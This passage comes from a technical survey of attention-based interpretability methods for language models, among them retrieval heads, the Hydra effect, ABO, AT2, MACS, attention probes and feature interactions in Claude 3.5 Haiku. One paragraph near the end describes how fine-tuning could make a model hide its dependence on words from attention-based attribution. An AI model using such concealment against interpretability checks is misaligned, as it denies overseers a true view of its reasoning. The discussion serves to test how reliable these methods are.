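Researchers still use this definition, for example in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), but tests on newer models show that it misses important heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-8B by how much attention went from the words of a question to the relevant passage, and needed only 70 examples to do so. Removing the top 32 of the model's 1,024 heads by this ranking made it fail the needle test almost completely. Removing the top 32 by the copying score, which included only eight of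 the same heads, caused a much smaller decline.

This is a problem for explanations based on the last position alone. The copying score uses the attention weights of whichever position is producing the next word, while the question-based score averages over all the question's tokens. The model may therefore do some of the search for the relevant passage at the question's tokens, before the last position attends to anything.

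A fixed list of heads also doesn't show how much the active heads change from one token to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the copying criterion separately at each step of an answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads met the criterion at each step, but 238 heads met it at least once. Only 28% of the heads active in either of two consecutive steps were active in both. In Qwen3-8B, 415 of 1,152 heads were active at some point.

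Lin and colleagues then ran Llama-3.1-8B twice for each token. They used the first run to identify the heads that were copying, and in the second they generated the token again without those heads. Removing them damaged performance far more than removing a similar number of random heads or heads from the fixed list. For verbatim copying, the attention weights of the last position therefore help identify the heads that a particular token depends on. Copying is a favourable case because the right source contains the word that the model generates. When a model paraphrases or draws an inference, there may be no matching word.

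### When later layers make up for a removal

In the same study, some heads started copying only after Lin and colleagues had removed others. Once the researchers had removed five or more of the active heads, an average of 4.5 to 7 of the 20 heads on the fixed list began copying. These couldn't fully replace the removed heads, and accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads had been removed. But when an experimenter removes only one or two heads, such replacements could hide most of the effect.

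McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this kind of compensation for whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. For each prompt and layer, they replaced the attention output at the last position with outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the token that the model had originally favoured. If we hold the final normalisation fixed, the change in this logit has two parts:

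$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{direct}} + \Delta_{\text{later}}$$

Removing a layer takes away what that layer directly added to the logit and also changes what all later layers add. The later layers usually made up for part of the direct loss. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, they restored about 70% of it, so removing a layer that directly added 1.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

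Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads in GPT-2 small, and suggested that dropout was the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which could teach the remaining parts to compensate. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout isn't necessary for this compensation, since their Chinchilla model had trained without it.

The 70% figure combines two processes with different implications. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more after the removal. In others, late feed-forward layers that normally lower the logit of the favoured token lowered it less. The invented numbers below give the same total effect for both.

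| What later layers do | Logit in the normal run | Logit after removal | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add 0.7, but only after the removal | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Subtract 0.7, but only in the normal run | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −0.3 |

In the first row, the prediction depended on the removed layer, so the small effect of removal is misleading. In the second, the layer's net contribution was small from the start, so its direct logit attribution of 1.0 is misleading. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter has to compare the later layers' contributions before and after the removal. McGrath and colleagues made this comparison and found both processes. Attention layers played a considerably larger role in the response when the removed layer was early, while almost all of the response came from feed-forward layers when it was layer 23 of 32.

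Cancellation may be common in recent models even when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors was about −0.2, where zero would mean unrelated directions. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

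Removing a layer from one of these models should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction. The pattern was absent in GPT-2. Much of the work on individual heads used GPT-2, so the amount of compensation measured there may not hold for newer models.

Compensation makes negative results hard to interpret. If removing a head changes nothing, the head may have had no effect, other parts may have replaced it, or later layers may already have been cancelling its output. Removing likely substitutes together can help, as in the experiments on retrieval heads, where the damage grew with the number of heads removed. McGrath and colleagues point out that partial compensation still leaves some effect to detect, and compensation in their data was typically partial.

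### Learning attention biases

Reweighting can also produce a score for every input token. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose attention bias optimization (ABO), which searches for the attention biases that make a chosen output token more likely. According to its title page, the paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference.

The idea came from a prompt that gave three passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin", in separate places. Asked for the password, the model favoured the first one, "Yin". Zhang and colleagues then added a growing bias to the attention scores of the sentence containing "Vin". The probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, and it replaced "Yin" as the model's answer.

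ABO gives each input token $i$ one bias $\alpha_i$, which it adds to that token's attention score in every head and layer. It adjusts the biases to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = -\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

Here $y$ is the target token, $x$ is the prompt, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. The first term rewards biases that make the target likely, and the second penalizes high biases on many tokens at once. A token's importance score is its learned bias alone, without its original attention weight.

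ABO looks for a small set of tokens that need high attention relative to the rest. Zhang and colleagues describe this as finding the minimal intervention, which is less accurate because the penalty doesn't measure distance from the unmodified model. Each token with a bias of zero adds 0.5 to the penalty, and a token with a negative bias adds less. Subtracting the same positive number from every bias would lower the penalty without changing any attention weight, because a softmax depends only on differences between scores. Each token's bias also applies at every position that attends to it, so the score isn't specific to the last position.

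A learned bias shows how attention could produce the target, which may not be how the model produced its answer. If the target were "Vin", ABO should learn a bias towards the sentence containing "Vin", even though the unmodified model assigned a higher probability to "Yin".

Zhang and colleagues studied 50 arithmetic problems that a model had answered incorrectly after apparently misreading a word. They chose the misread words by hand and added a bias that raised attention to them, and the model then answered 45 of the problems correctly. They conclude that lapses of attention caused the errors. That is plausible, but all 50 answers started out wrong, so any disturbance could only have raised the number of correct answers or left it at zero. Adding the same bias to other words would show how much of the gain depended on the chosen ones.

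### A test with 10,000-token prompts

Zhang and colleagues compared ABO with six existing attribution methods on a needle-in-a-haystack test. Each prompt contained instructions, a long passage of unrelated text, a sentence giving a password, and a question about it. The researchers counted only the instructions, the password sentence and the question as relevant. The table shows the share of each method's total score that fell on the relevant tokens in 10,000-token prompts.

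| Method | Mistral 7B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen 14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same score for every token | 0.72% | 0.82% |
| Size of the gradient | 1.17% | 1.43% |
| Gradient times input | 1.81% | 1.45% |
| AtMan (manipulates attention) | 3.12% | 2.83% |
| TokenSHAP (removes tokens in combination) | 3.73% | 3.81% |
| TDD (uses next-token distributions) | 4.39% | 3.51% |
| AT2 (Cohen-Wang and colleagues' trained predictor) | 5.59% | 4.99% |
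| ABO | 15.43% | 15.44% |

The claim that existing methods put over 90% of their score on irrelevant tokens is correct under this definition, since all six put at least 94% there. ABO does better, but still puts about 85% of its score on text its inventors consider irrelevant. None of the six is a plain attention map, although AtMan and AT2 use attention.

These percentages sound worse than they are, because a long prompt contains so many irrelevant tokens. Suppose 72 relevant tokens each score 10 and the other 9,928 each score 1. Every relevant token ranks above every irrelevant one, yet only 6.8% of the total score falls on relevant tokens. In the Mistral test, AT2 gave the average relevant token about eight times the score of the average irrelevant one. Such a method could be useful for picking out the highest-scoring tokens, but reading its scores as percentages of responsibility would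 be badly misleading.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the unrelated text has no causal influence on the answer, because the answer doesn't depend on its content. But this text can take attention away from the password sentence, and it determines where that sentence appears in the prompt. Removing it might well change the probability of the answer, and if so, a method that measures influence should give it some score. The first token also belongs to the instructions, so any score that a method gives to an attention sink there counts as correct.

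Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by removing the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measuring accuracy. With half the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B answered 81.7% of questions correctly using ABO's scores and 81.2% using AT2's. With 95% removed, the figures were 51.2% and 36.2%. ABO's advantage in this test appeared mainly when little of the prompt remained.

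## Attention weights as trained predictors of influence

AT2, the runner-up to ABO in Zhang and colleagues' long-prompt test, relies only on the claim that some combination of attention weights predicts how removing part of the text changes the output. This is weaker than the claim researchers have disputed since 2019, because attention can be good evidence of influence without explaining the output. The weaker claim can be true even if many large weights fall on unimportant words, or if other weights would have produced the same output. Experimenters can test it directly by removing text and checking the prediction.

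The simplest way to combine attention weights is to average them over all heads and layers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that in earlier work on tracing answers to a supplied document, averaging was the best of the attention-based methods but worked well only for some models. One likely reason is that heads differ so much. *RCStat* (2025) compares attention maps from a single layer for an example where the correct source was a number. The best head's weight fell precisely on that number, while the worst head's was spread over mostly irrelevant tokens. The average of all heads highlighted the number along with several unrelated tokens.

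### One coefficient per head

AT2 (Attribution with Attention) replaces the average with a weighted sum. The score of a source $s$ is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \theta_{lh}\, A_{lh}(s)$$

Here $A_{lh}(s)$ is the total attention weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to the tokens of $s$, averaged over the steps at which the model generated the output. The coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ sets how much that head counts. Each head has one coefficient, used for every text, so Llama-3.1-8B needs 1,024 coefficients.

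Take two invented heads and two sources, A and B. The rest of each head's weight goes to other parts of the prompt.

| | Source A | Source B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head 1, attention weight | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Head 2, attention weight | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Plain average | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Score with coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.55 |

The average ranks A first, and the unequal coefficients rank B first. AT2 learns which coefficients to use from the effects of removing text:

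1. The model answers a set of training prompts.
2. For each prompt, the experimenter masks a random half of the sources, on average, and measures how likely the model still is to generate a given sentence of its answer. This happens 32 times per prompt.
3. For each removal, AT2 adds up the scores of the sources that remain.
4. An optimiser adjusts the coefficients until these sums rise and fall with the measured probabilities as closely as possible.

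The fourth step uses the Pearson correlation between the sums and the sentence's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose a model with the two invented heads gives the following probabilities.

| Sources kept | Probability of the sentence | Sum of average weights | Sum with coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| A | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
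| Neither | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The log-odds correlate at 0.74 with average attention and at 0.99 with attention weighted by the unequal coefficients. Training starts from equal coefficients, which give average attention, and would move towards the unequal ones because head 2 follows the source that matters.

AT2 explains an answer to a new prompt by multiplying the attention weights by the stored coefficients, without removing any of the new text.

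### How well AT2 predicts removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples at a time, with individual tokens as the sources. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which summarised news articles or answered questions from supplied documents. They also tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. For this model, AT2 had to find the parts of the reasoning that influenced the final answer. They used 400 test examples from each dataset.

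The three baselines for AT2 were average attention, the size of the gradient with respect to each token's embedding, and a linear model fitted separately to each test example. Each linear model was fitted using between 32 and 256 removals from its example. With enough removals, this method is close to the best that a linear score per source can do.

AT2 consistently beat average attention and the gradient on both the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score. It performed about as well as the separate linear models that used many removals. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. In one example, Phi answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal by listing distances of 27, 21 and 25 yards. AT2 and the linear model with 256 removals gave similar results, with high scores for tokens related to the answer. Average attention gave its highest score to a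 seemingly arbitrary token.

AT2 needs less computation than separate linear models when there are many answers to explain. Training it takes 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 runs of the language model. A separate linear model needs at least 32 runs per answer to perform similarly, so AT2 needs less computation in total after about 2,000 answers. Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of a single run per answer, even when the software has to recompute attention weights that a fast implementation did not store.

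Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to improve answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two passages from a longer list. The model answered once, AT2 scored the passages, and the model answered again with only the highest-scoring ones. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than choosing passages by average attention or by 32 removals. The result shows the scores are useful, but it is weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a faithful method should give a high score to an irrelevant passage that misled the model, and so keep it.

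Whatever its coefficients, AT2 also gives the same scores to explain any word the model might choose next, because the model computes its attention weights before choosing. For example, if a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 and then picks one at random, AT2's scores would be the same for either word. The problem is smaller over a whole sentence, because later attention depends on the words already chosen.

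### Consistency across layers

Other methods also combine attention weights but choose the rule by hand instead of learning it from removals. Lan and colleagues call theirs MACS, for Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score. It multiplies the largest weights that a token receives in each layer, $m_l$, after a small adjustment:

$$C = \prod_{l} (0.8\, m_l + 0.2)$$

The added 0.2 keeps a token's score from falling to zero when the token gets no attention in one layer. Multiplying across layers favours tokens that get steady attention. In a two-layer model, a token with maximum weights of 0.9 and 0 scores 0.92 × 0.2 = 0.18, while a token with 0.45 in both layers has the same average but scores 0.56 × 0.56 = 0.31.

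Lan and colleagues tested MACS with Llama-3.1-8B on 350 questions from SQuAD. One measure is how well a method ranks the words of the answer above the rest of the passage, where 1 is a perfect score. MACS scored 0.601, AttnLRP 0.565, AtMan 0.315 and rollout 0.147. A second measure compares the effects of masking the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring words, so it is closer to measuring influence. On this measure, MACS (0.315) and AttnLRP (0.323) were about equal, and rollout scored 0.082. MACS slowed generation by about a quarter, and AttnLRP slowed it by more than half.

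The first result overstates MACS's performance. Lan and colleagues scored methods that produce a new map for every generated token on their best map, which they identified using the correct answer. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't identify that map. AtMan produces only one map for the whole response, so there was no best map to select.

In 97.68% of cases, the best map came from a step before the model began to write the answer. Lan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model finds the information in advance. That is plausible, but the result also means that the attention weights used to produce the answer word were usually not the ones that best identified its source.

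Attention sinks, tokens that receive a large weight in nearly every layer, are another problem because the formula gives them high scores whether or not they add anything to the output. The test couldn't reveal this at the first position because it scored only the words of the passage, which came after the instructions and the question.

### Gradients at the last position

A gradient can supply some of the information that attention weights lack. *Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026) multiplies each token's value vector by the attention the token receives from the last position and by the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the attention output. It adds up the results over layers and sets negative scores to zero. Apart from setting negative scores to zero, the product for one head is close to the value contribution to a logit.

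The main difference is that Grad-ELLM doesn't use the attention weights that the model computes with. Huang and Chan found that the softmax makes heat maps too sparse, so they instead rescale the attention scores linearly from 0 to 1. In the invented head that predicted "Paris", the scores of the first token, "France" and "is" were 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Rescaling gives weights of 1, 0.35 and 0 instead of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. "France" still gets the highest result, but "is" gets zero, although it contributed a little to the head's output. Grad-ELLM also discards negative scores, so it can't show that a word counted against the model's output.

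Its test results are hard to interpret because random scores did so well. The table gives averages over five datasets on Huang and Chan's corrected removal metrics, where higher is better.

| Scores | Llama, π-Soft-NS | Llama, π-Soft-NC | Mistral, π-Soft-NS | Mistral, π-Soft-NC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 1.115 | 0.383 | 0.491 |
| Random | 0.379 | 1.078 | 0.333 | 0.548 |
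| Raw attention, last layer | 0.278 | 0.430 | 0.307 | 0.354 |

Huang and Chan suggest that random scores came first on one Mistral metric because the influence on that model's predictions is spread over many words. This doesn't explain why random scores also beat all seven existing methods on both Llama metrics. In their other 2026 paper on the method, random scores came last on π-Soft-NS. Results on this metric vary too much between the two papers to settle how faithful raw attention is.

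*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to explain models that answer questions about images. For each generated word and each layer, the method applies the logit lens to the last position's state and computes the gradient of that word's logit with respect to each attention weight in the last row of the attention map. It gives more importance to heads whose largest gradient falls on the image rather than the text, and combines the image gradients into a heat map.

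This gradient differs from the attention weight. In the invented head, the gradient of the gap between "Paris" and "Rome" with respect to a position's weight is the effect per unit of weight, so it would still be 3.0 for "France" if the head had barely attended to that word. DEX-AR therefore indicates where more attention would raise the logit, which isn't always where the model got its information.

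To test the maps, Bousselham and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring pixels with an average colour, in steps up to 90% of the image. At each step they measured how much the perplexity of the expected answer rose relative to the original image, and they reported the area under the resulting curve. On object recognition with the model BakLLaVA, DEX-AR scored 18.10, compared with 11.47 for raw attention and 13.50 for the best existing method. With LLaVA-1.5, the difference between DEX-AR and raw attention was small (2.31 and 2.17).

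The scores on general questions about images are much less impressive than they look, because if the replacement had no effect, the curve would stay at 1 and the area would be 0.9. With LLaVA-1.5, DEX-AR scored 0.93 and raw attention 0.88, so covering the supposedly important pixels barely affected the expected answer.

Bousselham and colleagues also checked whether the heat maps covered the objects in the image. DEX-AR was best on all measures for three of the four models. For the fourth, PaliGemma, DEX-AR placed 20.4% of its total score on the objects, compared with 27.0% for an older gradient method. This test assumes that a model recognises an object from the object itself rather than from its surroundings, so it partly measures plausibility.

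None of the three papers compares its method with AT2. All three methods avoid training on removals, but each depends on a hand-chosen rule, such as multiplying layers or rescaling scores. AT2 has the advantage that its coefficients are learned from the quantity it is meant to predict.

### Detecting unsupported statements

Attention weights can also predict something other than influence. In *Lookback Lens* (2024), Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues used them to detect statements that a supplied document doesn't support. The idea is that a model may be more likely to invent something when it attends mainly to its own earlier words. As *LEMON* (2026) describes the method, each head at each step has an average weight per prompt token, $\bar{A}_p$, and an average weight per earlier response token, $\bar{A}_r$. The lookback ratio is

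$$\frac{\bar{A}_p}{\bar{A}_p + \bar{A}_r}$$

A classifier takes the ratios of all heads and predicts whether a stretch of the response is unsupported.

Chuang and colleagues tested the classifier on question answering and news summarisation. It did slightly better than one that read the model's hidden states, and much better than models that judge whether one text follows from another. It also transferred better between the two tasks, even though it did not always fit its training data perfectly. They then guided generation by having the language model propose several continuations and using the classifier to select the one most likely to be supported.

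The ratio compares average attention per token, so it differs from the share of attention on the prompt. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its weight to a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 0.2 to 20 response tokens. The averages are 0.0008 and 0.01, so the ratio is 0.07. With the same split but a prompt of 100 tokens, it would be 0.44. If a head puts most of its weight on a sink at the start of the prompt, that weight also counts as attention to the prompt, although the head may get no information from it. The classifier can learn to ignore such heads, but it may make errors on prompts much longer or shorter than those in its training data.

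A model can attend to a document and still misread it, so a high ratio doesn't show that the prompt supports a statement. The classifier detects a pattern that tends to accompany errors, but it doesn't identify the passage that caused a statement, so its ratios don't explain why the model made that statement.

### Attention probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal states of a language model without changing the model. Many probes read only the last position, since its state can hold information from the whole text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that this information is compressed and filtered, and that combining positions can recover information that no single one retains. An attention probe learns how to combine them. Given the states $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it computes

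$$b_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_j}}{\sum_{i} e^{q \cdot x_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{j} b_j\, (v \cdot x_j)$$

Here $q$ and $v$ are vectors that the probe learns in training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the single-head version to Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) and the multi-head version to Shabalin and Belrose (2025).

The weights $b_j$ look like attention weights, and people can shade a text with them in the same way. But a language model's attention head computes its query from the current text, while $q$ belongs to the probe and stays the same for every text. The shading therefore shows how much weight the probe gives each token.

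An invented example shows the difference. A model reads "She treated patients", and its state for each word has two components, one related to medicine and one to gender. The states are (0, 3) for "She", (1, 0) for "treated" and (3, 0) for "patients". A probe for the person's profession learns the query (1, 0), and a probe for gender learns (0, 1).

| Word | Profession probe | Gender probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
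| "She" | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| "treated" | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| "patients" | 0.84 | 0.05 |

Both maps come from the same run of the model, whose own attention weights are identical in both cases, so neither map can be the model's attention.

*ReLope* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a language model's answer will be correct. The probe's query starts near zero, so every token initially gets almost the same weight. Any pattern that later appears in the attention map comes from training the probe, because the language model and its states don't change.

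The research group EleutherAI tested attention probes on two Gemma models and found that a probe for a set of biographies attended to words related to gender. This shows that the states at those words helped the probe with its task, but not that Gemma would use them to predict the next word. A probe can even succeed on a model that has learned nothing. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports that probes did better than chance on a network whose parameters had been reset to random values, though they did far better on the trained network.

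Whether attention probes improve on last-position probes depends on the data. EleutherAI found that probes averaging over all positions usually beat last-position probes on one group of datasets and usually lost to them on another. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat averaging on the first group but were not clearly better than last-position probes on the second. The second result is surprising because an attention probe can imitate a last-position probe by putting all its weight on the last position. The difficulty therefore probably lies in training.

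Other comparisons also disagree. According to EleutherAI, McKenzie and colleagues found in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) that last-position probes did worse than every method of combining positions. Their probes read the states of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that taking the highest score at any position always did worse than using the last position, but its main comparison used a direction computed from last-position states, which gave the last position an advantage.

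### What a good prediction shows about mechanism

Unlike an attention probe, AT2 uses the language model's own attention weights and learns from changes in the model's output, so its success is evidence about the model. It shows that attention weights contain information about which parts of a text matter, and that average attention failed on a model like Phi-3.5-mini mostly because it gave every head the same importance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues qualify their claim of faithfulness with the phrase "at least with respect to representing the effects of ablating sources".

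The coefficients don't show which heads affected the prediction. Suppose a third invented head has the same attention weights as head 2, but its output matrix is all zeros, so it can't affect the prediction. AT2 would predict influence equally well if all of head 2's coefficient were moved to the third head. To find out which heads matter, an experimenter has to remove them, as Wu and colleagues did with retrieval heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show that the head with the highest coefficient attended to relevant-looking words, which suggests that the head matters but doesn't replace such a test.

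A single coefficient per head also only roughly approximates the effect per unit of attention weight, which varies by position. The invented head that predicted "Paris" gave the first token more weight than "France", so multiplying its weights by any positive coefficient would still rank the first token above "France". AT2 can rank "France" first only if other heads attend more to it than to the first token.

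AT2 also misses indirect routes. In the rollout example, information from a reached c only through b. Since c gave zero weight to a in both layers, AT2 would give a score of zero to a, even if removing it changed the output completely. Longer sources probably reduce this problem, because states get most of their information from nearby words, which usually belong to the same sentence. This may help explain why coefficients that AT2 learned on single tokens also worked well for whole sentences.

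### New kinds of text

The coefficients transfer reasonably well between tasks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained one version of AT2 on examples from each test task and another on a general collection of instructions with accompanying documents. The two performed similarly. For the reasoning model, they trained the general version on problems in law, logic and mathematics, and it also worked on reading comprehension and questions about political opinions.

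These tests cover a narrow range of prompts. In the document tasks, each prompt was a document followed by a request, and the general training set excluded prompts longer than 10,000 characters. Lan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that softmax attention becomes less sharp as texts grow beyond the lengths in a model's training data. If some heads lose sharpness sooner than others, the existing coefficients would give them too much importance.

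Fixed coefficients should also do worse when heads change roles. Lin and colleagues found, for example, that the heads that copy text vary from one token to the next. A coefficient reflects only how useful a head was on average in training. It would be least reliable for a head that is crucial in rare cases, such as a head that matters only in computer code when the training texts contained no code.

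Changes to the model are a more serious risk. A developer could fine-tune a model with the kind of penalty Pruthi and colleagues used, so that it gives almost no attention to certain words but still depends on them. Coefficients learned before the fine-tuning would then give those words scores near zero. Learning new coefficients might not help, because every head's direct attention to those words would be close to zero.

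Users can check for such failures without repeating the training by removing random sources from a sample of the new texts and comparing the results with AT2's predictions. With 50 texts and 32 removals each, this takes 1,600 runs of the model, a fortieth as many as the training took.

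## Why the model attends where it does

AT2, frozen sums and logit contributions all take a model's attention weights as given. They can show that information moved from an earlier position to the last one, but not why a head gave the earlier position more weight than others. In some predictions, this choice is the main thing to explain. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues give the example of multiple-choice questions in *Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 report from the AI company Anthropic. The model has to attend to one of the options to answer, and they write that "all of the interesting logic is involved in this choice".

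In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question. The question was in what year World War II ended, and the options were (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B". An earlier method from the same group, which froze the attention weights, traced this answer to the letter "B" in the list of options. That is accurate but unhelpful, because the method could have traced a wrong answer of "A" to the letter "A" in the same way.

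### A score as a sum of interactions

The states behind a query and a key are both sums of parts, so the score is also a sum, with one term for every pair of parts. If the last position's normalised state is $\sum_a p_a$ and the state at position $j$ is $\sum_b r_{j,b}$, then

$$s_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_a \sum_b (p_a W_Q) \cdot (r_{j,b} W_K)$$

A term is large and positive if the head's matrices turn the two parts into vectors that point in similar directions. As with logit contributions, the sum is exact only if we hold the normalisation scale at its observed value. In models that encode position during attention, the matrices also depend on the distance between the two positions.

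Suppose a hypothetical head answers the question about World War II. Its query has two parts, one that is the same in every text and one that is present when the model is about to give an answer. The keys can contain two features, "correct answer" and "year". The table shows how much each pair of a query part and a key feature adds to a score.

| Query part | Key feature "correct answer" | Key feature "year" |
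| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| About to answer | 2.0 | 0.3 |

All three options contain a year, but only 1945 has the "correct answer" feature. Its score is 0.5 + 2.0 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 3.0, and the other two options each score 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If the head attends only to these three positions, the softmax gives 1945 a weight of 0.86 and each of the others 0.07.

The "year" feature adds 0.5 to every score, so it has no effect on the weights. If we removed it everywhere, the weight on 1945 would still be 0.86. If the model were not about to answer, the scores would be 0.7 for 1945 and 0.2 for the others, and the weight on 1945 would fall to 0.45.

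A weight can also change when none of its own terms do. Suppose the model treats 1865 as partly correct, with the "correct answer" feature there at 0.8 of its full strength. The score of 1865 rises to 2.5, and the weight on 1945 falls from 0.86 to 0.59 although its score is still 3.0. The terms behind one score therefore explain only part of a weight, and the scores of the competing positions explain the rest.

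### Feature interactions in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To apply this sum to a real model, researchers have to choose the parts. Jermyn and colleagues first tried to learn them from the attention weights. Their method, QK diagonalization, learns pairs of features, one for queries and one for keys, and each query feature interacts only with its partner. The interactions add up to attention scores, and training brings the resulting weights closer to those of the real head.

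This worked poorly with the simplest kind of pair, in which each feature is a single direction. The reconstructed weights matched the real ones closely only when too many features were active at once. Around 1,000 features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and all of them concerned induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence by attending to whatever followed its earlier occurrence. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that a reasonable number of single-direction pairs might be unable to reproduce attention. They asked readers to treat all their results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

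Kamath and colleagues instead used features of the residual stream. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate each state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Each vector is a feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts where it is active. Substituting these sums into the score formula gives one term per pair of features, plus terms for a constant part and the autoencoder's error. Kamath and colleagues ranked the terms by size. They also calculated how much of the connection between features at two positions passes through each head, to choose which heads to examine.

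For the World War II question, a fairly small set of heads carried the information about option B. Their attention scores came largely from a "correct answer" feature in the keys at that option. This feature interacted with the constant part of the query and with a query feature that indicates the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. These heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the text calls for a choice. Kamath and colleagues tested this account by weakening the feature at option B and adding it to option A or C, and they report that the results supported it.

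Kamath and colleagues' clearest intervention used the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The important heads gave "Sally" high scores partly because its state contained a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the keys of 3% to 10% of heads, the model began to predict generic names for aunts. They did not change the values, so a head that attended to "Sally" could still have copied it. Other heads partly compensated, as in the removal experiments of McGrath and colleagues. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads.

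In a third case, the model answered "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the prompt said red. Kamath and colleagues had expected it to work out the color of a banana and compare that with the color in the prompt, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one group of heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and another group when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". An attention map averaged over all heads could shade "banana" equally in both cases, even though the answers were opposite.

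Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the method explains attention scores but not attention weights, and that they have no automatic way to find the competing positions that matter. The method also raises the question of what produces the "correct answer" feature. They traced it to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but could not follow the rest of the route because it passed through the autoencoders' errors.

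### Can a "correct answer" feature be the whole explanation?

A post on the forum LessWrong, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues that models must have a way to choose an option other than marking it as correct when they process it. If the options come before the question, the causal mask prevents the model from using the question when it processes the options, so it generally can't mark one as correct. Some models still answer well in this order. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 91.8% of a set of easy science questions correctly when the options came first, compared with 98.6% when the question came first.

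The post then compares which heads directly added the most to the correct letter's logit under each order. In three combinations of Llama 3 model and task, the two lists were nearly identical, and the top heads had the same ranking. If the same heads do the same thing in both cases, they can't depend mainly on a "correct answer" feature.

I think the first argument is sound but the second is weaker, because one head can respond to different features. According to the post itself, a circuit based on "correct answer" features might use the same heads as another circuit. Later work at Anthropic makes this more plausible. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the head that selected the answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. In other texts, the head matched different features that also marked content as relevant.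 These features were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together.

When the options come first, such a head could still select 1945 if the last position's query contained information about the right answer and the key contained the year. Nobody has tested this in the Llama models. The account by Kamath and colleagues is best read as explaining prompts like theirs, in which the question came first.

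### Features spread over heads and layers

All of this assumes that the head is a sensible unit to explain. Jermyn and colleagues tested that assumption with multi-token transcoders, networks that they trained to reproduce the effect of one layer from the states that enter it. A multi-token transcoder does this in three steps:

1. It calculates how strongly each of its features is present at each source position.
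2. It moves each feature to later positions with a weighted combination of the real heads' attention maps. Every feature has its own fixed set of head weights, which can be negative.
3. It converts the features that arrive at each position into an output vector.

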